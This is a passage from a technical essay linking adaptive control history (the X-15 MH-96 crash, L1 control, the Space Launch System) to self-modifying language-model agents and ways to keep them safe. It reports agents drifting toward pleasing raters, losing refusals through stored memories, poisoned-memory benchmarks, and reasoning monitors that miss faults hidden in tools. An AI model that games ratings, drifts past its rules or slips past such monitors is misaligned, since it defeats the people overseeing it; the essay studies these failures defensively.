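| Projection onto 0 to 10 | 10 | 0.056 | A range that contains a good gain and no dangerous one |

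Each repair gives up some accuracy and requires some knowledge of the plant or its surroundings. Projection seems the most useful for safety because it limits the gain directly, however large or persistent the disturbance is. It depends on finding the boundary first, as does Rasmussen's remedy of making the boundary explicit.

### The dispute over L1 adaptive control

Fast adaptation usually makes a controller less tolerant of delays. Anderson, quoted in Naira Hovakimyan's lecture slides, warned that adaptation and control can interact and become unstable when they happen at similar speeds. Rushby similarly says in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that the controller and the adaptation mechanism share one task and may interfere with each other.

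Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, promised robustness together with fast adaptation. In their method, the estimate θ may change very quickly, but the command passes through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes. For the one-variable plant, with κ as the speed of the filter, the command follows

u′ = −κ(u + θx)

According to Hovakimyan, the filter separates adaptation from robustness, so the controller can adapt as fast as its computer allows, and engineers can choose the filter to preserve a guaranteed tolerance for delay. The stability condition still requires a known upper limit on the unknown parameters.

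Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argued that the learning contributes nothing. Let m be the rate at which the designers want the deviation to decay, and let θ* = a + m be the ideal gain. The plant equation gives u + θ*x = x′ + mx, so the command above follows

u′ = −κ(x′ + mx) − κ(θ − θ*)x

The first term contains only numbers that the designers chose. By itself, it describes a PI controller, a fixed controller that responds to the present and accumulated error. Everything the controller has learned is in the last term. Ortega and Panteley proved that (θ − θ*)x goes to zero whenever the signals remain bounded. They also proved that if the PI controller cannot stabilize the plant, the L1 controller cannot either.

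*L1-Adaptive Control* analyzes a simple plant and concludes that adding the filter to an adaptive controller worsens its guaranteed performance and stability margins. It also warns that very fast adaptation can cause numerical errors and make the controller more sensitive to unmodeled dynamics. The method's proponents published a detailed rebuttal of these claims.

For the simplest case, the algebra leaves little doubt that an L1 controller approaches a fixed one. Ortega and Panteley quote an earlier paper in which Hovakimyan and coauthors wrote that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". Hovakimyan and coauthors argued in the same paper that the two designs are fundamentally different, because the fixed version has to invert the desired response explicitly. Proponents of L1 control have also developed versions for many other kinds of plant, which this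 algebra does not cover.

Successful flights alone cannot show whether L1 controllers work better than PI controllers. Ortega and Panteley expected such successes because they argue that L1 controllers behave like PI controllers, which are robust. A fair test would fly both on the same aircraft. If they behave alike, an engineer responsible for safety might be reassured, but could then install the fixed PI controller and avoid the extra complexity.

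### What a language-model agent lacks

The Lyapunov proof and the repairs rely on knowledge that engineers often have about a motor or an aircraft but not about a language-model agent.

| What the proofs use | Worked example | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A plant model | x′ = ax + u, with only a unknown | No equation for how customers and their requests respond to refunds |
| A reference model | The deviation should be zero | A written policy, with no reliable measure of error after each chat |
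| A bounded parameter set | Gains from 0 to 10 | Almost any text can enter the memory, and nobody has mapped which contents are safe |
| A known update rule | θ′ = γx² | A language model writes the lesson and might write a different one next time |

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) tests three methods that show how broad an agent's update rule can be, even when the model's weights are frozen. ReasoningBank retrieves accumulated memories, GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt, and Meta-Harness edits the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the code that runs the agent. No fixed list of numbers describes such changes. Fine-tuning has a known update rule, gradient descent, but engineers still lack a plant model and a safe set of weights.

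The reference model may be the most serious gap. In the worked example, engineers wanted to reduce x itself, and the controller failed because of a disturbance and a lag. The refund agent learns from ratings, so a proof that its rating errors go to zero would show only that it pleases customers.

### Attempts to supply the missing parts

The missing parts, a reference model and a stability analysis, are easiest to supply when a language model helps to control a physical machine. *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator* (2025) uses a language model to design a compensator, which is added to an existing controller so that the system matches a reference model. Because the machine is physical, the researchers could also carry out a Lyapunov analysis.

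*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) surveys such systems and gives a general condition for stability. If small disturbances cause only small deviations in the loop without the language model, and the model's error is bounded, the combined system stays near its target. The difficulty then lies in bounding the model's error. The survey discusses conformal prediction, a statistical method that estimates how often a model's answers will be right and lets it defer uncertain cases to someone else. Its usual guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those used for calibration, which may stop being true once the agent has learned something new.

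*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) tries to describe a whole agent in these terms. It uses one set of equations for the physical plant and the agent's memory, adjustable parameters, tool results, workflow and goals. It also defines five levels of agency, from a fixed controller to one that can redesign itself and revise its objectives. An agent that only accumulates memory is at the second level, and one that rearranges its own workflow is at the fourth.

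Engineers can already show stability for each kind of change separately, provided that parameters adapt slowly, the controller switches strategies infrequently and restructuring is rare. Eslami and Yu argue that these guarantees are not enough, because changes that are harmless alone can destabilize a system together. They derive limits that connect the speed of adaptation, the frequency of switching and the length of delays. Their argument applies directly to the refund agent, whose memory, tools and model may all change in the same week. But the equations assume a known kind of plant and set the ambiguity of human language to zero, which leaves out much of what makes a refund agent difficult to analyze.

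*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) models an agent's amount of drift, D, as changing at an average rate of α − ρD, with random noise of size σ. The term −ρD is the counterpart of leakage, since it pulls D toward zero more strongly as D grows. D then settles around α/ρ with a standard deviation of σ/√(2ρ).

Adding a recovery rate of 0.05 a week to the earlier random walk would keep the work around 10 units from its starting point, with a standard deviation of about 16. It would then very rarely reach the boundary 100 units away. A safety campaign of constant strength could not achieve this. But the result follows from an assumed equation, and a real recovery mechanism would have to measure D to respond to it.

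Some proposals require only a weaker kind of stability. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) checks whether an agent's internal changes stay within limits over a sliding window of time, and says that stability does not imply a correct answer. Such a check could also miss slow drift. In the worked example, the gain rises by 0.14 per second at 10 seconds, but by only 0.011 per second just before the loop becomes unstable. If engineers monitored only the change within each window, the controller would look steadier as it approached failure.

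*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes separating the process that changes an agent's memory from the process that governs those changes. *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026) tests a similar idea for prompts. In its experiments, a language model rewrites an agent's instructions after mistakes, but only when a simple rule, called a gate, allows it. The proportional gate allows a rewrite after any sufficiently large error. The integral gate keeps a running total of errors, with older ones counting for less, and allows a rewrite once the total passes a threshold. The derivative gate also checks the results of each rewrite and restores the old prompt if errors have increased.

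In one task, the agent had to learn which color went with odd numbers and which with even ones, while the rule reversed several times in 120 steps. Xu falsified 10% of the feedback at random. These are the averages over five runs with the model Qwen3-14B:

| Method | Accuracy | Calls to the rewriting model |
|---|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 47.8% | 0 |
| Proportional gate | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Integral gate | 89.7% | 10.0 |
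| Derivative gate | 83.3% | 7.4 |

The integral gate works somewhat like a dead zone, because an isolated error does not change the agent. In this task, it reached almost the same accuracy as the proportional gate with half as many calls. Xu did not prove that any of the gates keeps an agent stable.

The false feedback was also random, so its errors tended to cancel out. But the shop's ratings are biased toward refunds, like the constant disturbance in the worked example. An integral gate would add up that bias until it passed the threshold, then let the agent write it into its instructions.

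## The X-15 accident and later flights with adaptive controllers

The MH-96, an early adaptive controller, flew 65 times on the X-15 rocket plane. The pilot died in an accident on the 65th flight. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

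### A controller designed to work at its stability limit

NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber carried each aircraft to 45,000 feet (about 14 km) and released it. The fastest flight reached Mach 6.7. The X-15 steered in dense air by moving its tail surfaces. Near the top of a high flight, the air was too thin for these to work, so small rockets called reaction controls turned the aircraft.

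A gain that suited thin air could be dangerously high in dense air. Two of the three X-15s had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96, which adjusted its own gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by its gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. A high gain made the aircraft follow the model closely, but above a critical value the control loop began to oscillate.

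The MH-96 found the critical gain by trial. It raised the gain until an oscillation appeared, then backed off. In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the rule. If δ is the controller's command and G is a filter that passes only oscillations near a chosen frequency, the gain depends on

y = |G(δ)| − k

where k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. They put the chosen frequency at about 0.5 Hz, or one oscillation every two seconds. NASA's report gives no number, but places it above the aircraft's natural frequency and below the lowest frequency at which its structure vibrated.

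Unlike the controller in the worked example of parameter drift, the MH-96 could lower its gain, but only when the filter detected an oscillation. The aircraft's safety therefore depended on that one measurement.

### What the flights showed

With the MH-96, engineers did not need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics accurately or prepare a schedule of gains for different speeds and altitudes. The controller also tolerated changes to the aircraft, including wingtip pods and a layer of experimental heat shielding on one side of the tail. In a simulator, pilots using the MH-96 could fly versions of the X-15 that were uncontrollable without it.

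Dydek and colleagues report that pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the fixed-gain aircraft. The advantage was mostly in the thin air at the start of reentry, where the MH-96's higher gain damped oscillations sooner. One X-15 pilot called the MH-96 vastly superior in that phase and in flight above the atmosphere, but noticed little difference elsewhere. In 1970, Thompson and Welsh concluded in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that adaptive systems had not substantially improved handling overall, even on an aircraft with the X-15's range of speeds and altitudes.

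They also report that in practice the gain was usually above or below its critical value. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contained some oscillation at the frequency the filter passed, so the system lowered the gain unnecessarily. This was usually harmless, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain.

Setting the gain too high was more dangerous than setting it too low. A large, slow command could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation that should have lowered the gain. The gain then rose past its critical value. Once the tail surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators allowed, the oscillation sustained itself at a constant size, which engineers call a limit cycle.

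Calm flight caused a similar problem. The control linkages had some slack, so very small commands did not move the surfaces. Without movement there was no oscillation to detect, so the gain drifted too high until a larger disturbance briefly shook the aircraft. Engineers made the gain fall faster in such cases, which kept the shaking too small for the pilot to notice.

NASA's report describes two flights in which the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch commands had used up all the available movement of the tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll. In the example the report analyzes, the pilot had made only a modest pitch command, but the gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value for those conditions.

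Pilots also lost some familiar warnings. The MH-96 held the aircraft's attitude as its speed fell, without any change in stick force, so the aircraft felt "completely solid" until it went out of control. Thompson and Welsh attribute this to the way the system interpreted stick movements rather than to adaptation. Neil Armstrong's trouble on an early MH-96 flight in 1962 was also partly separate from adaptation. He tried to push the nose down while an autopilot mode was holding the aircraft's angle to the airflow, according to *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025).

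### The accident of November 15, 1967

Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force flew the X-15-3 that day, with a planned peak altitude of 250,000 feet and a full schedule of experiments. One experiment used a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod. According to NASA (2015), the probe had flown on an X-15 before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. Nobody had tested its commercial motor in thin air, where the motor's high-voltage part could produce electrical arcs.

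*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that the B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments, then switched the main attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally. During a planned wing-rocking maneuver, the aircraft banked further than intended and began to drift slowly to the right.

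The electrical noise also lowered the MH-96's gains. The gain itself mattered little at this altitude, but the system used it to switch the reaction-control rockets on and off. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the rockets came on when the average gain reached 90% of its maximum and went off when it fell to 60%. During development, engineers had found that a sharp stick movement could lower the gain and switch off the rockets. They changed the logic so that brief dips would not do this, but the noise kept the gain down much longer. According to Thompson and Welsh, the rockets were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere.

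No instrument showed Adams this. Each time he was due to maneuver, the rockets had just come back on, so the aircraft responded normally. Shortly after the aircraft peaked at about 266,000 feet, he began using a separate hand controller that fired the rockets directly. He apparently misread the display and turned the aircraft further away from its direction of travel. Working automatic controls would have resisted this turn.

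The aircraft was flying sideways as it descended through 240,000 feet. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01. During the spin, the large commands and rapid rotation hid the oscillations that normally lowered the MH-96's gains, and all the gains rose to their maximum. A circuit designed to detect a broken sensor also disconnected the yaw-rate signal because the aircraft was turning faster than the circuit's designers had allowed for.

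The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. The air was thickening quickly, so the gain should have fallen. It stayed high, and at 10:34:37 the MH-96 entered a limit cycle. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees a second, completing one oscillation about every 1.5 seconds. That left no effective control of pitch or roll. Seventeen seconds later, the aircraft began to break up.

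### Two reconstructions

Dydek and colleagues built a computer simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spin, and the adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. Unlike in the actual flight, the wing-rocking maneuver was not excessive and the aircraft never recovered from the spin.

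The simulation shows that a single severe fault could have produced much of this sequence, but not that the fault occurred. It includes the engine and aerodynamic surfaces but omits the reaction controls, which are central to NASA's account. It also replaces the pilot with a simple automatic controller, so it cannot model a pilot misreading a display. The recorded data are evidence against the assumed fault, because both tail surfaces were swinging together through 20 degrees after the spin, so the right one could still move normally by then.

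Thompson and Welsh published a plot of data from the flight, including the pitch gain, and Barshi and colleagues show the gains for all three axes. Dydek and colleagues relied largely on radio transcripts and wrote that no recorded flight data were available, although Thompson and Welsh's plot was already in print.

Dydek and colleagues then gave the simulated aircraft a modern adaptive controller. It used fixed gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight, and an adaptive part corrected them. The adaptive part's parameters were limited, and it accounted for how far the tail surfaces could move, so it did not adapt to errors caused only by a surface reaching its limit. With the same fault, the aircraft completed the flight.

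The 2008 paper concludes that with such a controller all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely, "without a single exception", but one simulated fault is not enough to support that claim. The new design also measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, and the paper does not test the fixed part of the controller alone, so adaptation may account for only part of the result. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) is more cautious and describes how the aircraft and controller might have interacted to cause the crash.

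NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) combines reconstructed flight data with an analysis of the MH-96 and emphasizes failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to management's failure to require tests of experimental equipment in flight conditions. They also blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the danger.

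The data reaching the ground from the aircraft became erratic as soon as the arcing began, and someone in the control room noticed unusually large movements of the pitch and roll actuators. The flight controller still told Adams that the aircraft looked "real good", and at one point that its heading was going in the right direction. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts that the original accident board recommended installing a direct reading of the aircraft's heading in the control room, so the room apparently didn't have one.

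The NASA account is better evidence for how the aircraft reached the spin than for what Adams saw and believed, because it connects the recorded drop in gain to the loss of the reaction controls. Adams's inputs suited the display's usual mode rather than the one selected, which is good evidence that he misread it, but not proof. The original board had suspected vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experimental maneuvers, which leaves open what happened later. They also judged that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission early, but this too is an inference, because nobody tried it.

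The explanations agree about the end of the flight. Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's destruction to the limit cycle, and think Adams could probably have prevented it by disengaging the system when he changed hand controllers, as the procedure required. They note that engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Thompson and Welsh wrote that the system "functioned as designed", but that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions. As at the English chemical reactor, the control algorithm worked as specified and still helped cause the loss.

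### Adapting around a fixed controller

The MH-96 had a minimum and a maximum gain, but no single range suited the whole flight. The critical gain is roughly inversely proportional to the effectiveness of the control surfaces. If their effectiveness increases tenfold during a dive, the critical gain falls to a tenth, and a maximum that was safe at the top of the flight becomes ten times too high.

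Later designs usually start from a conventional controller and let adaptation correct it. In the 2000s, NASA tested an adaptive neural network on a modified F-15. With one tail surface frozen to simulate a failure, adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll. NASA later used an F/A-18 to compare three simple adaptive controllers of increasing complexity, each correcting a non-adaptive controller.

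The same approach reached space on the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a fixed controller whose gains engineers schedule in advance for each stage of the ascent. The adaptive part multiplies the controller's command by a number K. Leaving out its limits and simplifying one filter, K changes at the rate

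K′ = c(E − S − (K − 1))

E grows when the rocket departs from its reference model, and S grows when the command oscillates rapidly. The last term is leakage, which pulls K back toward 1. The constant c sets how fast K adapts. If E stays at 0.5 and S at 0.2, K settles at 1.3, and the controller responds 30% more strongly than scheduled. When E and S both fall to zero, K returns to 1 and the controller responds as scheduled.

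The oscillation term came from the designs for the X-15 and the X-20, a planned spaceplane. But the rocket's controller does not search for its stability limit:

| | MH-96 | Space Launch System |
|---|---|---|
| Target gain in normal flight | The critical value | The scheduled value |
| What raises it | No detected oscillation | Poor tracking of the reference model |
| What lowers it | Detected oscillation | Detected oscillation, or leakage after an increase |
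| Limits | One range for the whole flight | A multiple of the scheduled gain, from 0.5 to 2 in the early design |

The limits are multiples of the schedule, so the permitted range moves as conditions change. A factor of two in either direction matches a common guideline for launch vehicles that a control loop should remain stable if its gain halves or doubles. A large error in the schedule could still put the whole range in the wrong place.

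NASA's engineers added adaptation to handle conditions they had not planned for. VanZwieten and colleagues cite a review of launch failures from 1990 to 2002, which found that advanced guidance and control might have mitigated 41% of the failures that began in other parts of the vehicle. They also give examples of failures caused by the control system itself. In 1995, a Conestoga rocket ran out of hydraulic fluid because its controller excited a vibration whose frequency the engineers had modeled wrongly.

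This purpose makes the adaptive part hard to test. Engineers normally run thousands of simulations with varied conditions, but the fixed controller could handle those variations, so K hardly moved. The engineers therefore designed extreme cases to break the system. They also checked whether K could destabilize the rocket by varying within its limits. In detailed simulations, adaptation increased the gain margin by an average of 5 decibels, a factor of about 1.8. Lyapunov analysis supported the parts that raise K and return it to 1, but the engineers knew of no such proof for the part that responds to oscillation. For that part, they used describing functions, a classical method of predicting limit cycles. Orr said in NASA's 2015 article that engineers relying only on simulation might have missed the X-15's limit cycle.

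In 2013, NASA tested the rocket's control software on a piloted F/A-18. A separate controller made the aircraft respond as slowly in pitch as the much larger rocket. The F/A-18 flew 95 launch-like trajectories, some under normal conditions and others with severe faults. In one set of tests, engineers deliberately made a vibration of the aircraft's structure unstable, and the software's adaptive part suppressed it.

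The rocket first flew on November 16, 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. K generally stayed within 10% of 1. The main exception was in yaw, as the boosters burned out with slightly unequal thrust, but K still stayed well within the range predicted by simulations. K was also more active in roll than expected, which the engineers traced to friction in the engine mounts. The flight is good evidence that the adaptive part did no harm on a normal launch, but little evidence about whether it could save a rocket in serious trouble. The evidence for that comes from simulations and the F/A-18.

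NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* (2026) records that the Space Launch System carried four astronauts toward the Moon on April 1, 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration* (2026) reports that the core stage shut down and separated as planned after about eight and a half minutes. The rocket's standard design had included the adaptive part of the controller since 2012, so it was presumably active again. If so, a controller that adapts in flight has now helped carry a crew to space. The adaptive part works within narrow limits and supplements a fixed controller that could manage a normal ascent without it.

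### Learned controllers on test aircraft

Other aircraft have flown with controllers that learned before takeoff. In December 2022, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified by the US Air Force for research. In 2023, the agents flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over.

The agents had learned largely through reinforcement learning in simulation, and their networks did not keep learning in the air. Engineers did change the software between flights, altering more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights. A learned controller like this is more like Cursor's Composer than the MH-96, because its behavior can change a great deal from one version to the next, but engineers can test each version before anyone flies with it.

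## Ways to constrain a controller that keeps changing

The shop never has a final version of the refund agent to test, because the agent may change after every chat, unlike the X-62A's networks, which stayed fixed during each flight. *Towards Patterns for Handling Safety Critical Adaptive Control Software* (Hauge and Stølen, 2011) describes the challenge as showing that a system is still safe after each round of adaptation. Engineers can restrict the update rule so that it cannot produce an unsafe controller, or check each change before it takes effect. They can also limit what the controller is allowed to do.

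### Restricting what the agent can learn

Projection restricts an update rule directly by stopping an adaptive controller's gain at the edge of a permitted range. Engineers can also freeze some parts of a language-model agent and limit what may enter the others. *ETA* (2026) describes robot-operating agents that may propose new guidance based on past tasks but cannot rewrite their tools, controllers or safety rules. No update may store an object's coordinates or reuse an old pose, presumably because these were right only for the earlier scene. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives a similar example for coding agents, which might be allowed to write new skills but not to edit security tests or expand their own permissions.

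The refund shop could freeze the weights, the policy and the workflow, and let the agent write only to its memory. It could also replace the free text in that memory with a few fixed fields, such as the customer's preferred language. This would stop the agent from recording that exceptions earn good ratings, but the agent would also learn almost nothing about handling difficult returns. The frozen parts can go out of date when the shop changes its products or policy.

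A filter on free text would let the agent learn more, but it is hard to design. Admitting only lessons from chats in which nobody broke a rule would not have kept out the lessons that made agents less safe in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, because those lessons came from harmless tasks. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends storing each lesson with its source, the confidence in the lesson and the conditions under which it applies. For example, a note that a quick refund settled a complaint about a broken vase is less likely to mislead the agent than a note that quick refunds settle complaints.

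Shao and colleagues tried a simpler measure, telling agents to use memories only for reference and to decide independently. Their coding agent's refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The average rate of unsafe responses in the customer-service test and the three accompanying tests fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent still solved 60% of 50 repair tasks, so the instruction did not make it less useful. But the instruction restored only a little over a quarter of the refusals that the agent had lost by storing memories.

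In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could repair their own memories. They gave each model a mix of correct and misleading memory entries and asked three rounds of related questions on subjects such as health and finance. The software stored each answer for the next round, and a simulated user praised risky shortcuts. One defense was a prompt with safety guidelines, and another added a tool for correcting memory entries. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in the third round.

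| Model | No defense | Safety prompt | Prompt and correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.1 | 53.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 84.4 | 72.3 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.0 | 65.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.4 | 94.3 | 82.4 |

The correction tool helped some models a great deal but added almost nothing for DeepSeek. It relies on the misled model to find the error in the memory, so the results probably depend on the model's existing knowledge of the subject. The tool also helped less when the memories recorded how to carry out a task with software. In the third round of those tests, Llama's unsafe rate fell only from 94% to 88%. Xie and colleagues designed the memories to mislead, so all these rates are much higher than a shop should expect in ordinary use.

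### Checking each change before it takes effect

Engineers can test each lesson a controller learns, even if they cannot say in advance which ones are dangerous. The agent proposes a change, and software outside the agent tries it on stored cases. The change takes effect only if the results are good enough, and the old version remains available. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends building the test set from past failures and incidents, then releasing the change to a small share of users first. In medicine, a manufacturer and a regulator can agree on such tests beforehand in a predetermined change control plan.

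*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an apparently useful change does damage. The agents worked with apps, command lines and simulated customers, and could write themselves a new rule after a failure. Where possible, the software then replayed up to three failed sessions and up to two sessions with results worth protecting, with the new rule in force. It kept the rule only if the relevant score improved by at least 0.05 on a failed session and no score fell by 0.05 or more on any session.

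The replays led to 383 rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged something that worked before. A check of only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The true number of harmful rules was probably higher, because two protected sessions cannot reveal much of the damage a rule might do.

The agents with this check also completed slightly more of their work. They scored higher than ordinary agents in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would produce. On retail customer service, the tasks closest to the refund shop's, scores rose by between 0.012 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole arrangement cost 1.72 times as much as the ordinary agent and took up to seven times as long. Tayebati and colleagues did not test an agent that adopted every rule immediately, so the gains may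 come from the rules rather than the checking.

Rules that pass separately can still do harm together. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent started 0.017 ahead of the ordinary agent and finished 0.016 behind, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. A further check retested the whole collection on stored cases, but it flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it missed a small decline spread over many tasks. All these scores measured whether the agent did its work. The refund shop would have to add a score for eligibility, or the check could approve a lesson that makes the agent faster but also more likely to grant ineligible refunds.

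The developers of Kicker, a personal health assistant, tested a check that does measure safety (*Safe Personal RSI*, 2026). They tried it on two deliberately risky edits to the assistant's instructions, one of which encouraged it to share requested mailbox details and ask fewer questions. The check compared the edited assistant with the current one, tried to repair any faults, and kept the current instructions if no version passed. Across three models, it rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 for risk and 8 because the assistant became less useful or more costly to use. On Qwen3-14B, adopting the edits without the check raised the number of violations in 140 attacks from 21 to 39 for one edit and 55 for the other.

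Repairing a bad edit was harder than rejecting it. None of the 20 repairs that the software built from templates passed. In a separate test, a language model rewrote the faulty instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna with more success:

| Instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna | Violations in 84 attacks | Tasks completed safely, of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky edit | 9 | 78 |
| Risky edit with a handwritten rule about authorization | 0 | 87 |
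| Risky edit repaired by a language model | 0 | 87 |

The handwritten rule did just as well, so engineers who can state a constraint clearly may not need an elaborate repair process. With zero violations in 84 attacks, the true rate could still be about 3.5%, even if the attacks were independent. The evidence is weaker than that because these were 28 attacks repeated three times. The developers say that the check gives no statistical guarantee. Only one test case involved information that the owner had agreed to share, so the test could hardly show whether the repaired assistant had become too cautious.

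Versioning and rollback are supposed to limit the damage when a bad change gets through. Deleting a bad memory entry may not be enough, though. Kicker's developers deleted a stored travel itinerary and confirmed that it was gone, but an entry reappeared after 11 idle minutes. The original conversation was still on file, and the software could extract the same fact again. The refund agent could also relearn a deleted lesson from the same chats and ratings, so the shop would have to keep the agent from accessing those too. Software rollback cannot recover a refund already paid, and *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out that it cannot undo physical harm.

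*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the strictness of a check should depend on how much a change can affect, because strict checks discard useful lessons and permissive ones let outdated or conflicting lessons accumulate. GitHub Copilot, for example, rechecks a stored fact about a code repository before using it and deletes facts that remain unused, while a new tool may need a full set of tests. The refund agent could immediately save a customer's preference for email, but save a lesson about who should get a refund only after testing it. Shao and colleagues would also have a human review any attempt to change the agent's basic goals or safety constraints.

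### How many tests a check needs

Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves 1% of the ineligible requests in a test, and the shop wants to notice if this rises to 3%. The engineers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual approximation for the number of test cases is

n = [(1.645 √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 √(0.03 × 0.97)) / 0.02]² ≈ 236

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The shop therefore needs about 240 cases for each check. (An exact calculation gives about 260, with an alarm at six or more wrongful approvals.)

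An agent that handles 1,000 requests a month and updates after each one goes through 1,000 versions. Testing every version would take 240,000 test chats a month, or 240 for every real request. Even if the agent never got worse, about 50 of the checks would raise a false alarm. Testing once a week is feasible, but the agent would change about 230 times between tests.

Small steps are even harder to detect. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 63,000 cases. This is another reason to compare each version with the one the supervisor approved in March rather than with the previous version.

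The shop has to test the agent faster than its behavior changes, and the practical way to do that is to slow the changes down. The shop could collect the agent's proposed lessons during the week, test them together on 240 cases, and switch them on only if the agent passes. This would take roughly one test chat for each real one. Lessons would take effect several days late, but customers would deal only with versions that had passed a test. The agent must not store anything from the test chats, or it may learn to handle the test cases better than real ones.

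### Leading indicators

Even with such tests, the shop needs to watch the agent at work. Counting losses is too slow, because wrongful refunds may come to light only when accountants look for them. Leveson's alternative is the assumption-based leading indicator, a measurement that gives warning when an assumption behind the hazard analysis is becoming false. For each important assumption, someone decides in advance how to check it and what to do if it fails. Four assumptions from the refund agent's loss scenarios could have these indicators:

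| Assumption | Leading indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads dates correctly | Errors on a fixed set of dated orders, tested whenever the supplier changes the model | Return to the old model |
| The agent knows of no exceptions beyond the policy | Memory entries that mention exceptions or ratings | Remove the entries and the chats behind them |
| The workflow always checks eligibility first | Payments with no eligibility check on record | Suspend automatic payments |
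| Wrongful refunds stand out to the supervisor | Share of planted errors that the supervisor catches | Reduce the number of cases per supervisor |

All four indicators can change before the shop loses much money. Three of them need no statistics to interpret, since a single payment without a check shows that the assumption is false. But the analysis behind the list may be incomplete, so the agent may become unsafe without breaking any of the listed assumptions.

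An agent's written reasoning can reveal that an individual decision is risky. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the reasoning of a personal assistant running on Kimi K2.5 and looks for risks the assistant has not resolved. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful responses when the assistant had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when the assistant had changed its tools. In the tool cases, the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was inside the tool.

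If the monitor did equally well on 1,000 refund decisions, of which 10 were wrong, it would catch about seven of the wrong ones and flag 96 of the right ones. The supervisor would see roughly 14 false alarms for every real one. People who see so many false alarms tend to stop reading any alarms carefully.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Indicators show a change only after it has begun, so the shop also has to limit the harm the agent can do in the meantime. Permissions are the simplest limit. The shop can let the agent look up any order but pay refunds only through software that checks the amount and the return. The shop has to test these limits separately from the agent's instructions. Kicker's developers gave their assistant read-only access to a simulated mailbox and found that a request to write a draft still reached the email provider, because their own software did not check the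 permission first. The request failed only because the provider, a separate organization, had its own check.

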